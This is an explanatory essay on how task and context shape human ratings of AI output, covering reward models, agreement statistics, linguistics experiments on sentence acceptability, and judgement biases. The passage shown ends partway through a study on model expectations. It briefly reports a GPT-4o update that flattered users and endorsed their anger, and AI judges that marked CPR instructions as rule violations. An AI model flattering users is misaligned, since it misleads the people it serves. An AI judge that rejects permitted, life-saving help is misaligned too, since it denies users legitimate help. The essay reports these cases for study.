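# Whether human ratings of AI output depend on the task and its context

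## What raters are asked, and how their agreement is measured

Companies that build AI language models pay people to rate the models' outputs. They use the ratings to train new models, compare existing ones and decide which versions to release. Raters (also called annotators or labelers) often know little about what an output is for, though its purpose can determine whether it is good. A paragraph of abuse is a bad failure from a customer-service chatbot but useful to someone collecting examples to train an abuse filter. OpenAI met this problem while developing InstructGPT, an early general-purpose model that learned from human ratings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they first asked labelers to judge whether each output was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation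 about how customers would eventually use the text.

Other rating questions have the same problem to a lesser degree. A rater who scores a reply for length, tone or caution without knowing the task may give a score that is wrong for that task.

### Where the ratings go

InstructGPT is a convenient case for seeing how ratings enter training. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, the text of a user's request. Each pair within a ranking counts as one comparison, so a ranking of nine outputs yields 36. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ it computes a number $r(x, y)$, and the difference between two such numbers gives the log odds that a labeler prefers one output to the other:

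$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Further training makes the language model more likely to produce outputs with a high reward. Because the reward is calculated from the prompt as well as the output, a reward model can in principle learn that hedging suits some requests but spoils the answers to others, but only if the labelers could tell the two kinds of request apart. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers were not the users and had to infer what the user wanted from the prompt alone.

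Researchers also use human ratings to test AI judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of people. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) consider human judgement the most informative way to evaluate output for many language tasks. They gathered 20 datasets of human judgements, with over 70,000 items, to see whether AI judges reproduce them.

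Developers also use ratings to decide what to release. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished.

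### The vocabulary of rating

Acceptability is a rater's judgement that an output is good enough, or fitting. Few studies use that word in their questions. Raters are instead asked which reply is better, whether a sentence sounds natural or whether an answer is safe, and they can judge an output favourably on one of these questions and unfavourably on another without contradiction. The task is the job the output has to do for its user. Context is whatever the rater knows beyond the output itself: the request, the earlier conversation, the user and the setting. A feature is a property a rater can score separately, such as length, hedging, humour or the wording of a refusal.

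Context can change the verdict on a reply even when the request stays the same. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations built to test this in AI assistants. In one pair, the user accepts only single-origin coffee brewed by hand and asks what to buy at a coffee counter in a market. Recommending the pour-over fits if the user's wristband holds enough credit for it, but is no help if the credit covers only the self-serve urn. The user's taste, the request and the four candidate replies are the same in both situations.

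Rating formats differ in how much of the judgement they leave to the rater. A holistic rating is one overall score or preference for the whole output. An analytic rating gives a separate score for each criterion, such as helpfulness or accuracy. A rubric sets out the criteria in writing and describes the levels of performance on each. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) draws on education research to distinguish general rubrics, which can be reused for other tasks, from task-specific ones. In one of the paper's datasets, experts gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 under a general rubric, then answered yes-or-no questions written for that particular instruction.

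In a pairwise comparison, the rater chooses between two outputs. The choice doesn't show whether either is good enough, since one of two useless replies will still be chosen. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a training set of over 40,000 comparisons, addresses this by giving raters seven options. Six range from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and the seventh is for cases where neither response is valid.

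The InstructGPT labelers used all these formats. They gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7, answered up to eleven yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gives harmful advice or expresses a moral judgement), and then ranked the outputs for the prompt. Their instructions for the final evaluations said that trade-offs between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness "will depend on the task". Truthfulness and harmlessness normally came first, but a much more helpful output could still rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes domain such as therapy, loan applications or legal advice. When labeling the training data, however, they had put helpfulness first, so the preferences used to train the model reflected different priorities from those used to test it.

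### What context can do to a set of ratings

If raters score some outputs, learn what the outputs are for, and score them again, the simplest possible result is a shift, in which every score changes by the same amount. If every score drops by half a point, the ranking stays the same, so a developer who wants only the best outputs still picks the same ones. But if a developer uses a pass mark, outputs that were just above it now fail. Pairwise comparisons can't detect a shift because it doesn't change the difference between any two scores.

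Context can also change which output raters prefer. The following invented scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, are for one reply that hedges ("this may help some people") and one that states its point plainly.

| Reply | Medical advice | Slogan writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 4.2 | 2.1 | 3.15 |
| Plain | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Hedging raises ratings by 1.2 points in medical advice and lowers them by 1.9 points in slogan writing. Averaging the two tasks gives a drop of about a third of a point, which is wrong for both. Statisticians call it an interaction when a feature's effect differs from task to task. An interaction doesn't have to reverse the effect, since hedging could help a lot in one task and a little in another. When the effect does reverse, no single rule about hedging works for both tasks.

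The average also depends on the mix of requests in the sample. With equal numbers of medical and slogan requests, the plain reply scores higher. Once medical requests make up more than about 61% of the sample (1.9 divided by 3.1), the hedged reply scores higher, although no rater has changed their mind.

Finally, context can change how much raters agree, even when the average score stays the same. In the same invented example, if raters aren't told the task, half might picture a medical question and give the hedged reply 4.2, while the other half picture a slogan and give it 2.1. The average is still 3.15, but the raters appear to disagree about hedging when they have actually guessed different tasks. Telling them the task would remove the disagreement. More context can also create disagreement, if a detail about the user divides raters who agreed about the text alone.

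### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters agree on some items by chance. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project that trained a model on choices between summaries, labelers agreed 72% of the time, but a labeler who picked between two summaries at random would agree with another labeler 50% of the time. Agreement was similar for InstructGPT, at 72.6% among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

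Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each accept 80% of outputs and agree with each other on 80%. If they judged independently, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the outputs and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each rater accepted only half of the outputs, chance agreement would fall to 0.5, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. For the summaries, where chance agreement is 0.5, 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44.

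Kappa therefore depends on how lopsided the verdicts are, as well as on how well the raters judge. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), which tests how language models handle Persian idioms and proverbs, shows this. Two native speakers labelled each output as correct, incorrect or hallucinated (an invented expression). They agreed on 91.5% of the outputs from GPT-4.1, with a kappa of 0.84, and on 94.0% of those from Qwen3, with a kappa of only 0.58. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 47% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for Qwen3. The paper attributes the high percentage for Qwen3 to clear fabrications being easy to spot. That may be right, but two annotators who both used one label most of the time would also reach a high percentage, and kappa would treat most of that agreement as chance.

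When verdicts split evenly, high agreement gives a high kappa. For the coffee-counter benchmark of Lu and colleagues, two annotators checked 200 pairs and agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the user's preference applied. The preference applies in one situation of every pair, so chance agreement is about half, and kappa was 0.985. When nearly all verdicts are the same, almost as much agreement can leave kappa below zero. Suppose two raters each reject one output in a hundred, but not the same one. They agree on 98% of the outputs, but chance agreement is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 98.02%, so kappa is about −0.01. This affects comparisons of ratings with and without context, because if knowing the task leads raters to accept nearly everything, kappa can fall even though they agree more often.

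Other statistics suit other kinds of rating:

- Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it works for any number of raters, for several types of scale and for data with gaps.
- The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the outputs themselves, and fuller designs split the rest into parts for raters and for tasks.
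- Kendall's tau takes every pair of outputs and counts how often two raters put them in the same order, minus how often they put them in opposite orders, as a share of all pairs (with an adjustment for ties).

Huynh and colleagues chose tau over kappa because AI judges tend to compress or shift their scores relative to people's. But a strict rater and a lenient one who order the outputs identically get a perfect tau, so tau does not detect the shift in scores that matters to a developer with a pass mark.

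How researchers clean the data matters as much as which statistic they use. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for their comparisons, weighted so that the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. They had collected three to five ratings for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most closely, and discarded the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points, so the 0.89 covers only the ratings that remained. They took large disagreement as a sign that an item was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Some of the discarded items may have been requests with an unclear purpose, where context would have helped most.

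### Reliability and validity

Agreement between raters is one form of reliability, which is how consistent ratings are across raters, occasions or tasks. The same rater may also judge differently on different occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 58.6% of those where they had first called one reply only slightly better. This small sample suggests that part of the disagreement between raters comes from inconsistency in each rater's own judgments.

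Validity is how far ratings track what they are supposed to measure, such as success at the task. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of AI judges, says that random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. Adding raters helps with random error. In the summary project, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But it doesn't correct an error that all the raters share. If every rater who sees the hedged reply without its task pictures a medical question, they will all score it near 4.2 and agree closely, but the person who wanted a slogan will get the wrong reply.

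*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found a case in which AI judges agreed on the wrong verdict. The judges were checking replies against rules that OpenAI publishes for its models. One rule tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, and to do so with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges followed the rule's wording but missed its purpose, marking reply after reply as a violation for explaining how to perform CPR, which might have saved the person.

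AI judges and people may agree only because they share a bias, as Bavaresco and colleagues note, so their agreement does not show that their ratings are sound. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that testing a model on the raters who trained it can show that it has learned to satisfy them, but not that their ratings capture what matters. The GPT-4o update is a fairly good example of this problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training reward, and then counted such clicks among the evidence for release. Those clicks record whether users liked a reply, which is a poor guide to its quality when the reply flatters them.

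Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a measure with enough evidence behind it in one context may not be valid in another, so researchers must check it again for each new use. On that view, a caution score that predicts good medical advice can't yet be treated as a valid measure of good slogans, even if its raters agree closely.

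## Judging sentences with and without surrounding text

For decades, linguists have collected ratings of sentences as evidence about grammar. A native speaker can tell whether a sentence sounds right even if nobody has said it before, so linguists can test a proposed rule on sentences that don't appear in any record of real speech. Some linguists have also tested directly what happens to the ratings when raters see the text around a sentence.

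The speaker reports acceptability, which for linguists means how natural a sentence sounds. Grammaticality is whether the sentence obeys the rules of the language. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), and the well-known sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell" shows why linguists need it. The sentence is grammatical and means that a horse that someone raced past a barn fell over, but most readers take "raced" as the main verb and then don't know what to do with "fell". *The empirical base of linguistics* (Schütze, 2019) describes an experiment in which people took ten seconds on average to read the sentence. In another experiment, people accepted the hardest sentences of this general kind only 25% of the time, no more often than ungrammatical strings such as "Who is strong killed that strike men".

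Juzek (2025), in *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)*, found that judgements of grammaticality and acceptability match in about 83% of cases, and that many sentences fall somewhere between good and bad. Acceptability here is narrower than the acceptability of an AI output, since a rater can find a sentence natural without knowing whether it is useful.

### What a passage does to the ratings

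In *The Influence of Context on Sentence Acceptability Judgements*, Bernardy, Lappin and Lau (2018) took one sentence from each of 100 English Wikipedia articles, machine-translated it into Czech, German, Spanish and French, then translated each version back into English. The originals and their four translated versions made 500 sentences, ranging from fluent to garbled. Online workers rated how natural each sentence was on a four-point scale. They saw it either alone or in bold between its neighbouring sentences, with the option to click through to the rest of the article.

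Average ratings with and without context had a correlation of 0.80, but the ratings given with context were closer together. Sentences rated below 3.28 without context tended to gain from it, while those rated higher tended to lose slightly. One original sentence, about a man who became president of a company, fell from 3.47 to 3.38. The version translated into German and back got his surname wrong and lost the company's name, yet it rose from 1.63 to 3.00. Bernardy and colleagues suggested that raters who can see the surrounding text attend more to its overall sense, so errors of form matter less. That could explain why poor sentences gain, but it does not easily explain why good ones lose.

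Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, designed a second study to find the cause. They used 50 Wikipedia sentences and the same four round trips, which gave 250 sentences, and had about 20 people rate each one from 1 (bad) to 4 (good) for naturalness. Different people took part in each of three conditions:

- No context: raters saw only the sentence.
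- Real context: raters first read the three sentences that came before it in the article and picked the topic of the passage from four options, which showed that they had read it. They rated the sentence on the next screen.
- Random context: raters did the same, but the three sentences came from an unrelated article.

After Lau and colleagues removed careless raters and outlying scores, each average was based on 15 to 18 ratings. Ratings with real context and ratings with no context correlated at 0.940, compared with 0.911 for random context and no context, and 0.891 for random and real context. The compression appeared again, as sentences that scored 1.5 or lower gained an average of 0.45 points when raters had read a passage, while sentences that scored 3.5 or higher lost 0.08.

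The random condition separates two explanations. If raters forgive a bad sentence because they can see what it adds to the passage, an unrelated passage shouldn't raise its rating. If reading any passage uses up attention, an unrelated one should have the same effect as a real one. Tired or distracted raters make more slips, and at the ends of the scale a slip can only move the average towards the middle. For example, a sentence averages 1 only if every rater gives it a 1, so any slip raises its average. The compression appeared with both kinds of passage, so Lau and colleagues attribute it mainly to mental load.

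Coherence also affected ratings. Raters in the real and random conditions had all read a passage, so their cognitive load was about the same, but sentences scored higher after their own passage than after an unrelated one. This gain was roughly equal for good and bad sentences, and it came on top of the compression caused by reading any passage.

Some of the compression may be due to chance. The lowest-rated sentences are partly those that happened to get harsh raters, so a new group would rate them a little higher even without context. In the study by Bernardy and colleagues, individual ratings of the same sentence had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so an average of 16 ratings is typically off by about 0.18 points. This error is far too small to explain a gain of 0.45, but it could explain most of a loss of 0.08. A fourth group that rated the sentences without context would have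 shown how much of the change was due to chance.

The wording of the question matters more. Lau and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not ask raters whether the sentence was natural in its context. The instructions were the same in all three conditions, and raters saw the passage on an earlier screen. The correlation of 0.94 therefore reflects how reading a passage affects judgements of a sentence's wording. If raters had been asked whether the sentence followed on from the passage, those in the random condition would presumably have rejected nearly every sentence, however well written. Bernardy and colleagues showed the sentence and its neighbours together, which may be one reason their correlation was lower, though the studies also used different sentences and rules for excluding raters.

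Context also made raters look less consistent. Bernardy and colleagues measured how well one person's ratings matched the average of everyone else's, and the correlation fell from 0.628 without context to 0.293 with it. Yet the standard deviation of the ratings for a single sentence hardly changed, from 0.71 to 0.76. Raters disagreed about each sentence roughly as much as before, but the sentences' average ratings were closer together, so the same disagreement obscured more of the differences between sentences. A developer who saw only the lower correlation might wrongly conclude that context made raters disagree more.

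### Sentences that context rescues

Linguists have collected many sentences that sound wrong alone but fine in the right context, although a missing word or a mangled name is an error in any context. Schütze describes a 1970 experiment by James Heringer in which none of 20 people accepted "John left until 6 pm". When Heringer added that John had left earlier and would be back at 6, 15 of 39 people accepted it, still fewer than half. The added context supplies a meaning that few readers find by themselves, in which "until 6 pm" refers to how long John will be away.

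Context can also supply a set of options. English speakers normally avoid asking "where what goes". David Pesetsky pointed out in 1981 that the phrase becomes possible if the speaker has just listed three transistors and three holes, and can't tell from the instructions which transistor goes in which hole.

How natural a sentence sounds can also depend on the question it answers. "It was Maria who broke the window" is a good answer to "Who broke the window?" but a strange one to "What did Maria do?", although its grammar is the same both times. Some linguists use this idea to explain why certain questions sound bad even when raters see them alone. *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025) discusses a pair that Namboodiripad and colleagues tested in 2022: "Who did the custodian unlock the door while admitting?" and the same question with "by" in place of "while". People rate the "while" version lower,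 even though the structure is the same. On this account, a question should ask about something central to the message, and a clause with "while" usually gives background.

In *Subject islands do not reduce to construction-specific discourse function*, Cartner, Kogan and colleagues (2025) studied questions that ask about part of a sentence's subject, such as "Which topic did the article about inspire you?" They concluded from three acceptability studies that a construction's function in conversation does not fully explain why such questions are bad. If they are right, the grammar is at least partly responsible, and a better-chosen conversation would not make these questions fully acceptable.

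Context can make a grammatical sentence seem ungrammatical. Stephen Crain and Mark Steedman showed people a story about a psychologist, followed by a sentence in which he "told the wife that he was having trouble with to leave her husband". If the story has two couples, readers understand "that he was having trouble with" as identifying which wife he spoke to, and the sentence makes sense. With only one couple, they take "that he was having trouble" as what he told her, and the ending makes no sense. When the story favoured the wrong reading, at least half of the people judged the sentence ungrammatical. Crain and Steedman concluded that showing no context is not the same as showing a neutral one. A rater who sees a sentence alone imagines a situation for it, and the experimenter doesn't know what that situation is.

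Context doesn't help every sentence, though. In an experiment with only 12 participants, Hiroshi Nagata gave Japanese speakers passages that suited the sentences but didn't bring out any unusual meaning. According to Schütze, this made no significant difference to their first judgements, and he suggests that people may already have imagined an ordinary context. Bernardy and colleagues, however, describe the same experiment as finding that context made people more lenient. Sidney Greenbaum showed in 1976, using sentences containing "dare", that other items in a questionnaire can also affect judgements, but Schütze treats this as a separate matter.

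In *Contextual modulation of language comprehension in a dynamic neural model*, Stern and Piñango (2024) more recently estimated how much context can help. "The oak tree has a motorcycle" sounds odd because "has" suggests that the tree owns the motorcycle or that the motorcycle is part of it. The sentence sounds better after a clause in which another tree has a car next to it. Stern and Piñango had 56 people rate ten such sentences on a seven-point scale. Each sentence followed either a clause about something near a tree or similar object, or a clause about one of its parts, such as a thick branch. Ratings were 0.28 points higher after clauses about nearness than after clauses about parts (about 3.5 versus 3.2), but still below the middle of the scale.

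This number warrants some caution. People saw every item twice, and the difference was statistically significant only in the second round. They also rated the opening clause and the target together, so part of the difference could come from the opening clauses themselves. Context may also help some raters more than others, since the gain was smaller for people who scored higher on a questionnaire about autistic traits, which the researchers use as a sign of lower sensitivity to context.

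### Why a high correlation can hide large changes

Even when ratings with and without context have a correlation of 0.94, a few sentences may go from unacceptable to acceptable, because a correlation describes the whole set and a few large changes can leave it nearly unchanged. Suppose 250 sentences have ratings with a standard deviation of 0.8, and context raises five of them by 1.5 points, half the length of a four-point scale. If those five started with the same average rating as the rest, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is still about 0.97.

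Like Kendall's tau, correlation can't detect a uniform shift in ratings, and it can't detect an even compression either. If context shrank the gaps between all the sentences' ratings to a tenth of their size, the correlation would still be exactly 1.

The choice of sentences matters just as much. Bernardy, Lau and their colleagues took sentences at random from an encyclopedia, where most make sense alone, and then introduced errors that context can't fix. Their results show how much context changes ratings of typical written sentences. Heringer and Pesetsky chose sentences because they depend on context, so their examples show how much ratings can change in particular cases. Whether a set of AI outputs needs context depends on which of these two kinds of sentence it resembles.

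### How repeatable the ratings are

Ratings of isolated sentences are very repeatable once researchers average over enough people. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, tested this with 300 sentences from articles in a linguistics journal. The sentences formed 150 pairs, each with one sentence judged acceptable in the article and one judged unacceptable. Some participants rated sentences on a five-point scale and chose the better of two sentences picked at random. Others gave each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence worth 100, and chose the better sentence in each of the original pairs. Some people made all their judgements twice, with a short spot-the-difference puzzle in between, while a separate group made them once.

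Scores from the same people correlated strongly across the two rounds, and scores from different people only somewhat less strongly. Both rounds were part of one session of about half an hour, so the result shows that judgements are stable over minutes but gives little evidence about stability over weeks. Scores from different methods correlated at between 0.74 and 0.95. The five-point scale did very well, and about 13 ratings per sentence brought its results close to their maximum reliability. Langsford and colleagues also used that scale to test whether one sentence in each of the 150 pairs was significantly better than the other. With new raters, 17 verdicts changed between a clear difference and an inconclusive result, but none reversed.

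Lappin (2019) reports that ratings collected as yes-or-no answers, in four categories and on a sliding scale correlated at 0.92 or more. Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida have compared linguists' published judgements with those of large groups of ordinary speakers. Dillon and Wagers (2019), in *Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory*, cite them for the finding that formal experiments in many cases agree with linguists' informal judgements.

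Ratings of the Wikipedia sentences with and without real context correlated at 0.94. On the five-point scale, Langsford and colleagues' scores also correlated at 0.94 with those from an earlier study of the same sentences, with no change in context. The comparison is loose because the two sets of sentences differ, but it suggests that real context changed the order of the Wikipedia sentences little more than a change of raters would have.

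Much of this reliability comes from averaging. If $r_1$ is the correlation between two single raters, the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of $n$ raters is

$$r_n = \frac{n r_1}{1 + (n-1) r_1}$$

Bernardy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.628 between one rater and the rest, which implies an $r_1$ of roughly 0.39. With raters like these, the average ratings from two groups of 16 would correlate at about 0.91, while those from two groups of three would correlate at about 0.66.

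### From sentences to AI replies

The effect of mental load probably carries over to AI text. A rater who reads a long conversation before judging a reply has more to keep in mind than one who reads three sentences from Wikipedia, so ratings might bunch together at least as much. A team that compares raters with and without context can mistake this bunching for an effect of knowing the task. It can avoid this by giving another group unrelated background of the same length, as in the random condition.

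The small effect of context on how sentences ranked is much less likely to carry over to AI output. In the Wikipedia studies, sentences differed mainly in how badly translation had damaged them. Current AI models rarely write garbled sentences, so their replies differ more in what they say and whether it suits the request. *Information Value* (Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández, 2023) analysed ratings of conversation, which are closer to this case. Raters read a few turns of dialogue and scored how plausible a next turn was, from 1 to 5. The candidates for each dialogue were the real next turn and nine turns picked at random from the same collection.

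Giulianelli and colleagues used language models to generate likely next turns, and measured how much each candidate differed from them in wording, sentence structure and meaning. Distance in meaning predicted the ratings best, with correlations of −0.70 for telephone conversations and −0.58 for written dialogue. When they applied the same method to the in-context ratings from Bernardy and colleagues, structure was the best of the three predictors, but its correlation was only −0.23. A standard measure of how improbable a sentence's wording is did better, with a correlation of −0.56.

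The design explains part of this contrast. Nine of every ten candidate turns belonged elsewhere, and raters were judging fit, so meaning was bound to matter. But people who rate AI replies often do a similar task, judging which of several fluent replies suits the request. So do translation raters who see a whole document and judge whether a sentence belongs in it.

The high reliability of sentence ratings doesn't necessarily extend to ratings of AI replies either. Linguists often average a dozen or more ratings per sentence, and their sentences range from perfect to nonsense. Wang and colleagues had only three to five ratings for each comparison of AI replies, and the replies being compared may be equally fluent. Chance affects each result more when there are fewer ratings and the items differ less.

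## How comparison items and expectations shift a rating

People who rate AI output usually work through a queue, so each reply comes after others that may be much better or much worse. They may also know which model wrote a reply and how good that model is supposed to be. Both the earlier replies and these expectations can change the rating, even though the reply and what its user needs stay the same.

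### The rest of the batch

The psychologist Allen Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes a rating as a compromise between an item's position in the range of items a person has seen and its rank among them. Parducci developed this idea, called range-frequency theory, in the 1960s:

$$J = wR + (1 - w)F$$

$J$ is the judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. $R$ is how far the item lies along the range from the worst item to the best, $F$ is the share of the other items it beats, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

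Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and a reply has a quality of 6 on some underlying scale. In a batch with qualities 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, the reply is halfway between the worst and the best, so $R$ is 0.5. It beats three of the other four, so $F$ is 0.75 and $J$ is 0.625. In a batch with qualities 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10, it is still halfway between the worst and the best but beats only one of the other four, so $F$ falls to 0.25 and $J$ to 0.375. On a rating scale from 1 to 5, the same reply gets 3.5 in the first batch and 2.5 in the second.

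A reply can even score lower than a worse reply in another batch. The reply of quality 7 in the second batch has an $R$ of 0.625 and an $F$ of 0.5, so it scores 3.25, while the reply of quality 6 in the first batch scored 3.5. This can't happen within one batch, because $R$ and $F$ both rise with quality. A single outstanding reply also lowers the scores of the others. If the best reply in the second batch had a quality of 18 instead of 10, the reply of quality 6 would keep its rank, but its score would drop from 2.5 to 2.0.

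Parducci tested the theory in 1968 with small cash prizes. Participants turned over cards to win money and rated how satisfying each win was from 1 to 7. One group won 1 to 21 cents at a time, mostly near the top of that range, and the other won 7 to 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. The average win was 14 cents in both groups. With $w$ at 0.5, the theory predicts average ratings of 4.5 for the first group and 3.5 for the second, and the actual averages were 4.5 and 3.4.

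The prediction comes from averaging the formula over a whole batch. The ranks always average out to 0.5, which leaves

$$\bar{J} = 0.5 + w \, \frac{\bar{S} - M}{\text{range}}$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average quality of the items and $M$ is the point halfway between the worst and the best. If a new AI model made every reply better by the same amount, $\bar{S}$ and $M$ would rise together and the average rating wouldn't move. A team that had one group of raters score the old model and another group score the new one could therefore miss a real improvement. This assumes that raters judge replies only against others from the same session. Most raters have used other chatbots and bring some standards with them, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

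Parducci lists ten comparisons from published experiments, most of them on simple stimuli such as the size of squares or the sweetness of lemonade. In all ten, people gave a lower rating to an item near the middle of the range when most of the other items were high. The difference was between 11% and 42% of the scale, or roughly 0.4 to 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Text quality is harder to judge than sweetness, and these experiments don't show how large the effect would be for AI replies. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied the theory to a somewhat closer case, ratings of hypothetical students based on their exam scores.

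### One output alone or two side by side

Range-frequency theory treats quality as a single quantity, but real outputs differ in several features, some much easier to judge than others. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary would pay about $24 for A or $20 for B, but those who saw both would pay more for B. The $4 difference between students who saw only A and those who saw only B could be due to chance (p = 0.1), though the change in preference when students saw both was highly significant.

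Hsee explains this by differences in evaluability, meaning how easily a person can tell whether a feature's value is good without something to compare it with. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore bases the rating mostly on the cover. A student who sees both can easily tell that B has twice as many entries.

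Hsee then tested this by making a difficult feature easier to judge. Students priced two CD players, one with better sound and room for 5 discs, the other with worse sound and room for 20. The description gave sound quality as a percentage of distortion, which meant little to most students. Some of them also learned that players on the market ranged from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

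| What students saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | $228 | $204 |
| One player | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, plus the range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, plus the range | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw only one player and didn't know the range valued the larger player more. When students knew the range, they preferred the player with better sound, whether they saw one player or both.

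In another experiment, 294 students rated a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar exam. When they knew nothing else about the exam, raising the score from 1,100 to 1,400 raised the average rating only from 5.13 to 5.84. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the same increase raised the average from 3.04 to 8.30.

Judgements of what is acceptable can reverse too. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Max Bazerman and others in which people judged settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating. People looking at a single settlement can easily see that it is unequal, but find it hard to judge whether $600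 is a good result.

Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a meeting of the psychology society SIPS, reports a replication with 403 people in which the finding held up reasonably well. In every study, people who saw only one option again valued the lesser one more, with effects between 0.32 and 0.99 standard deviations. The evidence that people choose the greater option when they see both was weaker.

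None of these experiments used AI output, but the same problem probably affects ratings of it. Someone who reads one summary of a long report can spot a typo or a curt tone, but may not notice that the summary omits a point another one includes. Ratings of one output at a time are therefore likely to give too much weight to polish, especially if raters let that good impression raise their scores on other criteria (a halo effect). Pairwise comparison should help raters judge features that are hard to assess in a single output, such as the completeness of an answer or the efficiency of code.

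Comparing replies side by side also makes trivial differences easier to see. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues revisit Hsee and Jiao Zhang's 2004 argument that people usually compare options when they choose but experience only one afterwards. Most chatbot users likewise see one reply. A slightly warmer tone could therefore decide the comparison even if no user would notice it in a single reply.

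In their account of evaluability, Hsee and colleagues also assume that people already know whether more of an attribute is better, as they do with dictionary entries and exam scores. This limit matters more for AI output, because whether hedging is better depends on the task. A rater who sees a hedged reply beside a plain one will easily notice the hedging, but still won't know whether the user wanted medical advice or a slogan. If raters don't know the task, the comparison could make them give hedging more weight in the wrong direction.

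Neither judging options side by side nor judging them one at a time is right for every purpose. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either format is reliable. *When two wrongs make a right* describes a case where people do better with one option at a time. People tend to assume that each extra mile per gallon saves the same amount of fuel, but the savings shrink as mileage rises. People who see only one upgrade are also less sensitive to its size, and the two errors partly cancel out.

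The CD player example suggests a compromise for AI output. Raters could see a weak and a strong reply to the same kind of request, then score one reply at a time. This would give them some idea of what is possible, and they could still reject a reply that isn't good enough.

Examples like these can cause anchoring, in which a judgement stays too close to a value the person saw earlier. Sashank Santhanam and colleagues studied anchoring in ratings of conversational agents in 2020, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. They found anchoring might explain why some ratings were more consistent. If every rater starts from the same example score, their ratings will be closer together even if the example is misleading.

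### What people expect of a model

Expectations can also come from a description that raters read before they see any output. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 162 people each used one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. They first read a page with a model's name, its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and a comparison with others in its family. A third of the participants read about the model they were about to use, another third about a stronger model (the oversold group), and the rest about a weaker one (the undersold group). Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms.

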